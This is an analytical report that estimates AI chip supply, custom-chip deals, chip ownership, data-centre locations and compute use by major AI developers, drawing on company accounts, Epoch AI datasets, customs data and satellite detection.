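The contract doesn't specify whose chips will sit on those interposers, so TSMC can use them for Nvidia, AMD, Google or anyone else. They may not add to TSMC's total output if they replace interposers it would have made itself.

### OpenAI's letters of intent for memory

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix had signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, its data-centre programme. The announced target was 900,000 DRAM wafers per month, which SK said was more than twice the industry's HBM capacity at the time.

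Converting the target into chips suggests that it was a distant goal for the suppliers' factories rather than a quantity that OpenAI had agreed to buy. If a DRAM wafer gives about 1,000 GB of working HBM, as a rough assumption, 900,000 wafers a month would be enough for 4.7 million B200s, which need 192 GB each. That is 56 million a year, nearly seven times the number of GPUs that Fubon expects Nvidia to supply to all customers in 2026. Some of the wafers would have become ordinary server memory, but even a quarter of them would have provided more HBM than Nvidia needed.

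Firm orders near this scale would leave other evidence. Samsung and SK Hynix might report large customer advances or file supply contracts with the Korea Exchange, and OpenAI or a partner buying for it would have to finance the purchases. Without such evidence, a forecaster should count none of the 900,000 wafers as OpenAI's. Nvidia's memory commitments don't specify a number of wafers, but they are better evidence because Nvidia reports them as obligations in its accounts.

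### How a reservation displaces other chips

Suppose the world's memory makers can supply enough HBM for 10 million AI chips next year, and Nvidia has reserved enough for 6 million. If Nvidia pays to reserve enough for another million, its competitors can make 3 million instead of 4 million, and the world total is still 10 million. An analyst who added Nvidia's extra chips to an existing forecast without subtracting anyone else's would overestimate the total by 10%.

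A reservation raises total output only if it leads the supplier to build something it wouldn't otherwise have built, and only once the new lines are running. Until then, it is mainly a claim on existing output. Nvidia's prepayments probably add some capacity, since suppliers are using the money to build factories. But its 2028 packaging capacity will be partly idle if memory or logic remains scarce.

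Other customers are responding with their own reservations. AMD announced in May 2026 that it would invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's chip industry for packaging and manufacturing partnerships, and said in October that it would invest more. Google has reportedly reserved enough packaging at Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. At 10 chips per wafer, the rate that DIGITIMES's forecasts imply for TSMC, these would need the equivalent of 300,000 CoWoS wafers. The Taiwanese estimates of Intel's EMIB-T capacity that year are 480,000–540,000 equivalent wafers. Google would take more than half, leaving less for Microsoft and anyone else who goes to Intel because TSMC is full.

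Dedicated capacity can lower the world's total output of AI chips. If Nvidia's sales fell short in 2029, its dedicated packaging lines at SPIL could sit idle while AMD was looking for packaging capacity. SPIL could ask Nvidia to release the lines, but whether Nvidia would have to agree depends on contract terms that neither company has published.

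## Custom-chip partnerships between AI developers and chip firms

Nvidia sells the same GPUs to many buyers, so its orders for wafers or packaging don't show which AI developer will get the chips. A custom chip has fewer possible users, because one company designed it for its own work and few others can use it. But most of the evidence about volumes comes from design partners' financial accounts, which rarely name customers.

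### How a developer commissions a chip

The developer usually decides what the chip should do well and designs its overall architecture. A design partner turns the architecture into a physical layout that a foundry can manufacture. The chip then goes through the same fabrication and packaging stages as an Nvidia chip, and TSMC often does both.

Google designs the TPU's architecture, while Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom, as Epoch AI explains. Broadcom, rather than Google, is therefore TSMC's direct customer for these wafers.

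Broadcom turned OpenAI's design for its first chip, Jalapeño, into silicon and supplied the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks, according to Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to launch Jalapeño intelligence chip*. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reveals its first in-house AI inference chip ‘Jalapeño’ developed with Broadcom* (2026) names TSMC as the foundry. OpenAI says it took nine months to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the foundry. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time at two to three years. If other developers can work as fast, outsiders will have much less warning of a new chip.

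Amazon does more of the work itself through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it owns. Marvell and Alchip help with Trainium, but Epoch AI notes that they reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom does from the TPU. Their revenue is therefore a weaker guide to the number of Trainium chips. Asianet Newsable's *AVGO Stock Dips 4% After-Hours* reports that Marvell and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, are expanding their work for large cloud companies. An estimate based on Broadcom's accounts will miss any TPUs Google orders through another partner.

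### Who uses the chips, and whose accounts they appear in

Jalapeño is the easiest custom chip to track because OpenAI plans to keep the chips for its own use, so nearly every Jalapeño counted would be running OpenAI's models. Jacobs, in *OpenAI debuts Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip*, contrasts this with Nvidia's GPUs and Google's cloud TPUs, which are available to outside customers.

TPUs are harder to assign to one company. Apple, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence have all used them through Google's cloud, and Anthropic buys whole racks of them from Broadcom. Epoch counts every TPU as Google's, which reflects who designed the chip but overstates how many Google has for itself.

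Broadcom doesn't break down its AI semiconductor revenue by customer. It reports a single figure that combines networking products with custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, for several customers. In 2024, Google and Meta were the only two large buyers, and Meta disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Epoch AI subtracted that from roughly $8–8.5 billion of custom-chip revenue and attributed the remaining $7–7.5 billion to Google. By June 2026, Broadcom was describing six core customers, according to AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, so estimating one customer's spending by subtraction would now require figures for the other five.

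### Broadcom's unnamed $10 billion customer

In September 2025, Broadcom disclosed a $10 billion order for custom AI chips from a customer it didn't name. TrendForce, citing CNBC, reported that many people guessed the customer was OpenAI. That guess must have seemed even more plausible in October, when OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they would develop accelerators together.

It was wrong. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts on 11 December that the customer was Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that Anthropic had ordered racks of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, and later placed a second order worth $11 billion for delivery in late 2026.

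The guess was wrong about both the buyer and the chip. An analyst who attributed the order to OpenAI would have credited OpenAI with a large supply of a chip it hadn't yet unveiled, and would have left the order out of the totals for Anthropic and for TPUs. At Epoch's median price of $12,000 for an Ironwood, $10 billion would buy about 830,000 chips, but the true number is probably lower because the racks also contain other equipment.

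Part of the confusion came from the word "customer". Tan had counted Anthropic as Broadcom's fourth custom-chip customer, although it was buying a chip that Google had designed. In December he said two other customers preferred to develop their own accelerators, according to Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4*. His count therefore mixed companies that commission chips with one that buys another company's design. OpenAI did have a partnership with Broadcom, but that was not evidence that it had placed this order.

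Analysts should leave an order from an unnamed buyer unassigned until the buyer or the seller confirms the name. Weighting the order by probability can mislead too. An analyst who thought OpenAI was 60% likely to have placed a $10 billion order might have added $6 billion to OpenAI's total, when the right figure was either $10 billion or zero. Showing both cases would have been better. Misattributing an order doesn't change the estimate of world supply, but it can badly distort a comparison between two developers.

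On the December call, Tan said that a fifth customer had placed a $1 billion order for late 2026 but declined to say whether it was OpenAI.

### Google's TPUs in the first quarter of 2026

Epoch AI estimated TPU volumes for early 2026 from Broadcom's revenue forecast for its second fiscal quarter, which ran from February to early May:

$10.7 billion of AI revenue − 40% for networking = $6.42 billion for custom chips

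$6.42 billion × 85% for Google = $5.46 billion for TPUs

Broadcom supplied the first two numbers. Epoch assumed the 85% figure, which falls between the roughly 90% it cites for 2025 and the 78% the bank HSBC forecast for 2026.

To convert dollar amounts into chip counts, Epoch estimates a price for each version of the TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to what Broadcom pays to have the chip made. For example, if an Ironwood (TPU v7) costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.4, or $12,500. Epoch's median estimate for the Ironwood is $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. The smaller v6e costs Google about $4,100.

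Epoch's results for the first calendar quarter are:

| Version | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 | 310,000 | 232,000–399,000 |
| TPU v6e | 131,000 | 29,000–229,000 |
| Total | 441,000 | 261,000–628,000 |

The split between the two versions contributes most to the width of the total interval. It affects the total because a v7 costs almost three times as much as a v6e. The v6e accounts for 30% of the chips but more than half of the interval's width. Its upper bound is nearly eight times its lower bound, while Epoch's price range for it is only $3,400 to $5,000, so most of the spread must come from uncertainty about how many Google ordered. Google publishes little about this, and Epoch relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts.

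The interval for the total chip count is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the ends of the v6e and v7 intervals, which would be right only if both counts were always high or low together. But Google's spending is limited, so more v6e chips usually mean fewer v7s.

A simpler calculation shows how much each assumption matters. It divides $5.46 billion by the average chip price for a mix of 70% v7 and 30% v6e, which gives 567,000 chips, and then changes one assumption at a time. The range for the v6e's share combines opposite ends of Epoch's two intervals.

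| Assumption | Range | Resulting number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google's share of custom-chip revenue | 78–90% | 520,000–600,000 |
| Networking's share of AI revenue | 33–40% | 567,000–630,000 |
| Price of a v7 | $9,800–14,700 | 474,000–675,000 |
| v6e's share of chips | 7–50% | 477,000–678,000 |

On this test, the price of the v7 matters as much as the split between versions, and both matter far more than the 85%. One semiconductor research firm put the v7's price at $8,000, which would give about 800,000 chips, well above the top of Epoch's interval.

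The starting figure of 567,000 is also higher than Epoch's 441,000. Part of the difference arises because January fell in Broadcom's previous fiscal quarter, for which it had forecast only $8.2 billion in AI revenue. Adjusting for this lowers the simple estimate to about 540,000. The average chip would have to cost nearly $11,800, almost as much as a v7, to lower the estimate further to 441,000. Epoch's simulation must therefore use higher prices or lower revenue than its published medians imply, and 441,000 may be somewhat low.

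Broadcom's forecast was accurate. Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%* (2026) reports actual AI revenue of $10.8 billion for the quarter, which would raise the count by only 1%. The networking share is less stable. Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that custom chips made up 73% of AI revenue in the following quarter, so networking had fallen to 27%. An analyst who kept using 40% for networking would have estimated that quarter's custom-chip revenue at $10 billion instead of $12.2 billion.

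The 85% figure will also need updating soon. Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and 2028, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Anthropic is buying TPUs, which Google designs, so TPUs could still account for most of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue even if Google paid for less than half of it.

### Amazon's Trainium

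Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that it had received them or that it was already running them. Epoch AI treats 1.4 million as the number delivered by the end of 2025 and suggests a margin of about 10%.

Epoch AI then spreads the total over time, estimating shipments of 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 for the four quarters of 2025, or growth of roughly 17% a quarter. Continuing that trend gives about 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch allows 30% either way, or 273,000 to 507,000. Two of its three methods extend the 2025 trend. The third checks the result against Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of which won't go to Trainium.

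The trend also covers only Trainium2, which Amazon is replacing with Trainium3. Epoch treats all early 2026 shipments as Trainium2, although Trainium3 was already in production. In September, Chen reported that Annapurna had obtained more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity as Amazon sent more AI chip designs to the foundry. Trainium3 uses that process, so Trainium2's growth in 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

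Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips add little to the total computing power of its custom chips. Estimates of how many it deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million, but each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power. Even a million would supply less than a fifth of that total.

Amazon owns the Trainium chips, but Anthropic probably uses most of them. Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic uses 60–90% of Trainium2 chips, or between 840,000 and 1.26 million.

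### Deals measured in gigawatts

Developers and chip firms now often state the size of their largest deals as the electrical power the chips will need. The table lists the main statements about Broadcom's custom chips. The OpenAI total comes from The Tech Portal, the March figures for Anthropic from SiliconANGLE (2026), the description of Anthropic's April agreement from AllMind's transcript, and the September figures from Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*.

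| Date | User | Stated size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | About 10 GW of custom accelerators | 2026–2029 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 1 GW of TPUs, then more than 3 GW | 2026, then 2027 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Another 5 GW of TPUs | From 2027 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Another 5 GW of TPU v8i, then 10 GW more | 2027, then 2028 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | More than 5 GW of the next Jalapeño | 2028 |

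The 3 GW, the April agreement and the September figure for 2027 all seem to describe the same growth in Anthropic's TPU supply. Adding them up would count some chips twice and give 13 GW for 2027 instead of 5 GW.

The deals also differ in how firm they are. VectorShift's summary of Broadcom's December 2025 call describes OpenAI's 10 GW as an "agreement/alignment" for 2027–2029, with little revenue expected in 2026. By June 2026, Tan was describing a contractual commitment to deploy OpenAI's chips, according to VectorShift's transcript. OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chip that month, and Broadcom had begun shipping it by September. These first shipments show that the programme is real, but they don't show that OpenAI will take the full 10 GW.

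CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports that in April 2026 Broadcom agreed to develop and supply future generations of Google's TPU, and to provide networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. The agreement supports the assumption that Broadcom's accounts will remain useful for tracking TPUs, but it has no stated size, so it can't be used to count them.

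The number of chips in a gigawatt depends on the power each one needs, and the best-known evidence for that comes from Anthropic's first TPUs. Design Drifter's *Broadcom Reveals $21 Billion Mystery Customer* (2025), a blog post, gives a million chips and more than 1 GW, which works out at roughly a kilowatt per chip:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,000 watts per chip = 1 million chips

At 1 kilowatt per chip, Anthropic's 5 GW for 2027 would be 5 million chips, nearly a fifth of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators that DIGITIMES forecasts for the year. But newer TPUs may use more power, and at 1.5 kilowatts each, 5 GW would be 3.3 million chips. The chip count for OpenAI's 10 GW is even less certain because, according to Jacobs, neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has released full specifications for Jalapeño. Anything from 0.7 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip seems possible, which would mean 6.7 million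 to 14 million chips.

Power is a better starting point than dollar figures for estimating the number of chips, because it is unclear what the dollar figures cover. In June 2026, Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, completed $35 billion of financing for 1 GW of Anthropic's computing capacity. At $12,000 per TPU, $35 billion would buy 2.9 million chips, almost three times the estimate from power. The financing probably also covers complete racks and other equipment. Tan has said that Broadcom will ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, and he linked that sum to about 30 GW. This comes to less than $12 billion per gigawatt, a third of the Anthropic figure.

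The financing also makes Broadcom's sales weaker evidence of what Anthropic can afford. Campbell and Pau report in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that Broadcom is providing a financial backstop for the $35 billion order. Broadcom is therefore taking on some of the risk of its own sale. If lenders lost confidence, the two companies would probably find it harder to reach 15 GW in 2027 and 2028, even if Anthropic still wanted the chips.

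Chips that Broadcom has shipped may not be running yet, either. Tan told analysts in September that the company could ship "significantly more" but had to consider whether customers could deploy the chips in time. Millward reports that memory shortages and late data-centre buildings could cause delays. For this reason, Tan said the $350 billion of shipments didn't mean that all 30 GW would be running within the two years.

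### Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

There is much less evidence about other developers' chips. Microsoft has designed the Maia 100, which The Indian Express' *What is OpenAI and Broadcom’s ‘Jalapeño’ AI chip* lists alongside the TPU and Trainium without giving a volume. Microsoft also plans to host Jalapeños in its data centres, and someone tracking chips by the building they are in could easily mistake those for Microsoft's own supply.

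In September 2026, Tan said he expected production shipments of a version of Meta's chip, MTIA, for inference and recommendation, according to SiliconANGLE. Recommendation means choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, so even an exact count of MTIA chips would overstate the compute Meta has for running language models.

Anthropic may be planning its own chip. The Information has reported that the company is in talks with Samsung to manufacture one. The talks may not lead to an order, so a forecast shouldn't include these chips yet. If the project goes ahead, Samsung would make the chips, so they wouldn't appear in TSMC's accounts.

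### Chips for inference and claims about training

Many of the chips in these deals are for inference. OpenAI describes Jalapeño as an accelerator for running large language models. Epoch AI classes Google's TPU v5e and v6e as inference chips and the v5p and v7 as training-focused. The v8i that Anthropic will use in 2027 is probably also for inference, since Google gave the same suffix to the v4i, an inference-only chip.

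HotHardware reports that OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia's GPUs for training. A forecast of OpenAI's largest possible training run should therefore start with those GPUs and add Jalapeños only if there is evidence that OpenAI trains models on them. It should not count OpenAI's 10 GW as computing power for training the company's next model.

However, the labels don't strictly limit how the chips can be used. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called Jalapeño "a very general purpose device", although he was talking about its use with language models. Some training methods also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers, which inference chips can handle, and learns from how well those answers score.

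Inference chips can also increase training compute by taking over work from GPUs. Suppose a developer has a million GPUs and uses 600,000 of them to answer requests. If it moves half of that work to custom chips, it frees 300,000 GPUs. It could then train on 700,000 GPUs instead of 400,000 without buying more training chips.

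## Where the chips go after the factory

Factory records end when a finished chip leaves for a server maker. An observer then has to establish separately who owns the chip, which building it is in and who is using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The deal moved the computing power from SpaceX's own AI lab to a competitor, but neither ownership data nor a satellite image would have revealed the change, because the owner and the building stayed the same.

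Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset for each question: *AI Chip Owners*, *Frontier Data Centers* (now called *AI Data Centers*) and *AI Chip Users*.

### Who owns the chips

The owners dataset divides the sales totals described earlier among buyers. Most of the work concerns Nvidia, which has many customers and rarely names them. It does tell investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest ones. In the quarter to January 2026, the top five supplied slightly over half. Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, the American "hyperscalers", which run the largest fleets of data centres.

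Analysts' estimates help to divide that half among the five. On average, they attribute 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought little else, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was about 19% ÷ 0.88, or 21–22%. Hyperscalers also pay an estimated 5–10% less than other customers, so Epoch AI calculates that they get 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

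Company accounts provide a rough check on these estimates. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of 11%, its spending on Nvidia products would have fallen as a proportion of its capital spending in 2025, while it was building AI data centres faster than ever. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

The evidence is much better for CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of power capacity, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. Epoch AI converted this into about 247,000 GPUs by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. At typical rental prices, the resulting fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue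 of $5.1 billion.

By the end of 2025, the dataset's total was 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, break it down as follows:

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Others | 3.36 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the dataset counts H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is much lower, because one Blackwell counts as about two and a half H100s. The named companies' total is consistent with other figures in the dataset. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's computing power to the five hyperscalers, or 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding about 550,000 for xAI, now part of SpaceX, and 780,000 for CoreWeave gives just under 15.7 million. Google has the most, around 5 million, mostly TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the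 AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Nobody has followed the 15.7 million chips from seller to buyer, so Koopmanschap and Barten make the method sound more exact than it is when they describe them as traced to their owners. The model assigns revenue to companies using estimated shares, and its 90% interval for Google's Nvidia chips alone runs from 955,000 to 1.59 million.

Errors in those shares have a large effect on "Others", because that category is whatever remains after subtracting everyone else. If the true figure for the hyperscalers were 5% higher, "Others" would shrink by about 700,000, or a fifth. Epoch AI found a mistake of this kind in April 2026, when it discovered that it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated "Others" by around a million.

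The "Others" category includes known owners such as Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and dozens of neoclouds. It also includes most "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote and companies usually own. These projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI's dataset leaves out the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Its figure for Chinese customers excludes smuggled chips, which now have their own category, and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

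### What customs data on servers can add

Contract manufacturers assemble many AI servers in Taiwan and Mexico. Malaysia also has server assembly plants, as well as a growing number of data centres. Customs agencies in these countries publish the value of server imports and exports, usually every month and by trading partner. An analyst can divide that value by a price per GPU to estimate how many chips moved.

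Epoch AI puts the price of a rack of GB200s, including networking, at just under $50,000 per GPU. If Malaysia imported $2 billion of servers from Taiwan in a month (an invented figure) and they were all AI racks at that price, they would contain about 40,000 GPUs. If half the value was ordinary servers, they would contain about 20,000.

Malaysia also exports $1.5 billion of servers that month. These could include all the AI racks that arrived from Taiwan, with their 20,000 GPUs, or they could all be ordinary servers, including some built locally. The trade totals are the same in both cases, so the analyst can say only that between zero and 20,000 of the GPUs stayed in Malaysia.

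Re-export can also make the world total too high. When Taiwan ships GPU boards to Mexico and a factory there builds them into servers for the United States, the same chips appear in both countries' exports, and an analyst who adds the two will count them twice. The safest approach is to count only imports into the country where the servers will run, but customs forms often list the next stop rather than the final destination.

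Tariff codes cause the other large error. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, which standardizes the first six digits of each code. Its code for processing units, 8471.50, covers both an ordinary web server and a rack with 72 GPUs. GPU boards shipped separately may fall under a code for computer parts, which also covers laptop components. Some countries add their own digits to separate these products, but the extra digits differ between countries. A sharp rise in value per kilogram is a useful hint that a shipment contains AI hardware, since GPUs cost much more than the equipment around them.

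Published trade statistics rarely name the importer either. They are most useful for showing when a country is receiving far more servers than its known data centres could hold, which gives investigators a reason to look for other sites or onward shipments.

### How many chips have a known address

Epoch AI's data-centre dataset began with 13 of the largest sites in the United States, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Researchers find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier work, then use images, permits and company statements to estimate each site's power capacity and computing power. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly 10 km of each other.

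Epoch AI estimated that Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, had 590 megawatts of power for computing equipment and about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, or 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The ratio at other sites depends on which chips they use. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt supports about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 1,200 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the dataset's coverage at 15% of the 20.2 million total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Analysts have so far estimated an owner for about five times as much computing power as they have located. Part of the gap exists because the project looked only for the largest sites. The gap may have narrowed, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists an update on 23 November 2026 and a report that month on a Huawei data centre in China.

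An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), reached similar coverage with a different method. It compiled about 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and web searches, and included only those that had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading system when they started running. It covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. The two coverage figures shouldn't be added together, because SpaceX's Colossus appears in both datasets.

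The survey's low coverage limits what it can establish about countries. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China 15%. But the dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so only 8–15% of world capacity is confirmed to be in the United States. Pilz and colleagues think the sample is broadly representative. One reason to doubt this is that Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, yet they found few of its TPUs because Google discloses little about where it puts them. Coverage was better for the systems that matter most for advanced models, and the survey included about half of those used in the 25 largest known training runs.

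Chips missing from every known site may not be in a data centre yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12–16 million were running. The lower figure assumes six months between sale and operation, and the higher figure assumes three. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months early in 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

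### Satellite detection by size of data centre

Cooling equipment is one of the main signs of an AI data centre from above. According to TechSpot, the chips produce so much heat that the equipment extends outside the building, usually around its edges or on its roof. Power supplies are visible too, but they are not always next to the data centre. The gas turbines for Colossus 2, near Memphis in Tennessee, are across the state border in Mississippi, so someone who checked only Tennessee's permits would have missed them.

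The best published evidence on accuracy comes from a small test in 2025. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centres from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are too few to measure an error rate. A classifier that could recognise half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. A perfect score on large data centres doesn't measure false alarms either. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 of them.

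Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the results to the kind of cooling that data centres of each size need. The counts in the table draw on a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. That estimate is probably too low for the largest class because it missed some company-owned and Chinese data centres.

| Computing power | Power needed | How it looks from above | Data centres at least this large |
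|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

The 10-megawatt limit lets more computing power go unnoticed with each generation of chips, because newer chips do more computing per watt. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 10 megawatts can run about 6,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 12,000 H100s.

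This hardly matters for tracking the biggest developers, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It matters far more for a treaty with a threshold of a few thousand chips or fewer.

Outsiders can't easily check how analysts read the satellite images. SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies and doesn't publish it. Epoch publishes its methods, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

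### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent them from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google and Meta have the opposite problem for an outside observer, because they own far more chips than their AI labs use. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates for the end of 2025:

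| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figure of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
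| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | The size of the Colossus sites |

The documentation gives SpaceXAI 635,000 instead of 615,000, probably because the higher figure includes a one-in-three chance that another group of chips at Colossus 2 had started running by 31 December.

"Use" here means that the chips were available to the developer, since outsiders don't know how many were idle. The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's running capacity if that capacity was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. Much of the rest probably went to smaller AI developers and to other kinds of AI, such as Meta's recommendation systems.

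OpenAI's figure is the most solid because the company published its power capacity. Epoch AI assumes that the power OpenAI added each year was split among Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's sales. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million, 6% below the power-based estimate. The two estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

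The estimate for DeepMind takes two steps:

4.98 million owned by Google × 69% running = 3.42 million

3.42 million × 46% for DeepMind = 1.58 million

The estimate that DeepMind's models account for 46% of Google's AI computing power is uncertain. Google has said that about half of that power serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, and says both shares involve significant guesswork. The true total could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so it is unclear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more computing power, even though Google owned almost three times as much as OpenAI rented.

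The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's chips. The memo also came from a competitor. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI considers that share plausible because Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for those chips.

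Spending has become a worse guide to the number of chips because rental prices have changed so much. From October 2026, SpaceX was due to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and the price is roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Long contracts in 2025 cost $1.30–1.60 per hour. An analyst applying those 2025 prices to the monthly payment would have estimated 790,000–970,000 H100-equivalents, too high by a factor of about three.

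These contracts also mean that the size of SpaceX's data centres no longer indicates how much compute its own lab can use. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and 2 in mid-2026, but its agreement with Anthropic left at most around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI.

It isn't always clear which company should count as the user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on computers that OpenAI doesn't control. Counting those computers as OpenAI's could raise OpenAI's compute total by up to about 25%. Epoch AI leaves them out, but it includes the equivalent computers in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue.

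### Research, training and inference

A company can use the same chip to train a model one week and serve customers the next, and no public source records the change. Estimates of how computing is split between the two uses come mostly from reported annual spending.

The best figures are again for OpenAI. In 2025 it spent about $8 billion of its roughly $16 billion computing budget on research and development, including training, and most of the rest on inference. Epoch AI therefore divides OpenAI's computing power about evenly between the two, with a larger share for research and development in 2024. This assumes that a dollar bought the same amount of computing power for either purpose. If OpenAI used older, cheaper chips for inference, for example, inference would have taken more than half of the chips.

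Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work before the final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. If that was still true of OpenAI in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of its computing power that year.

| Developer | Estimated split in 2025 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About half research and training, half inference | Reported spending |
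| Anthropic | More than half research and training | Reported spending |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps 1 million H100-equivalents for research and training, out of 1.58 million | Alphabet's research costs, which include staff and other expenses |

There is no comparable estimate for Meta's lab or SpaceXAI. Even for DeepMind, the sources are hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's computing power. Google's cloud business used half, which would leave 10% for search, advertising, the consumer version of Gemini and everything else Google runs on AI chips. Epoch AI points out this tension and treats the 40% as one piece of evidence among several.

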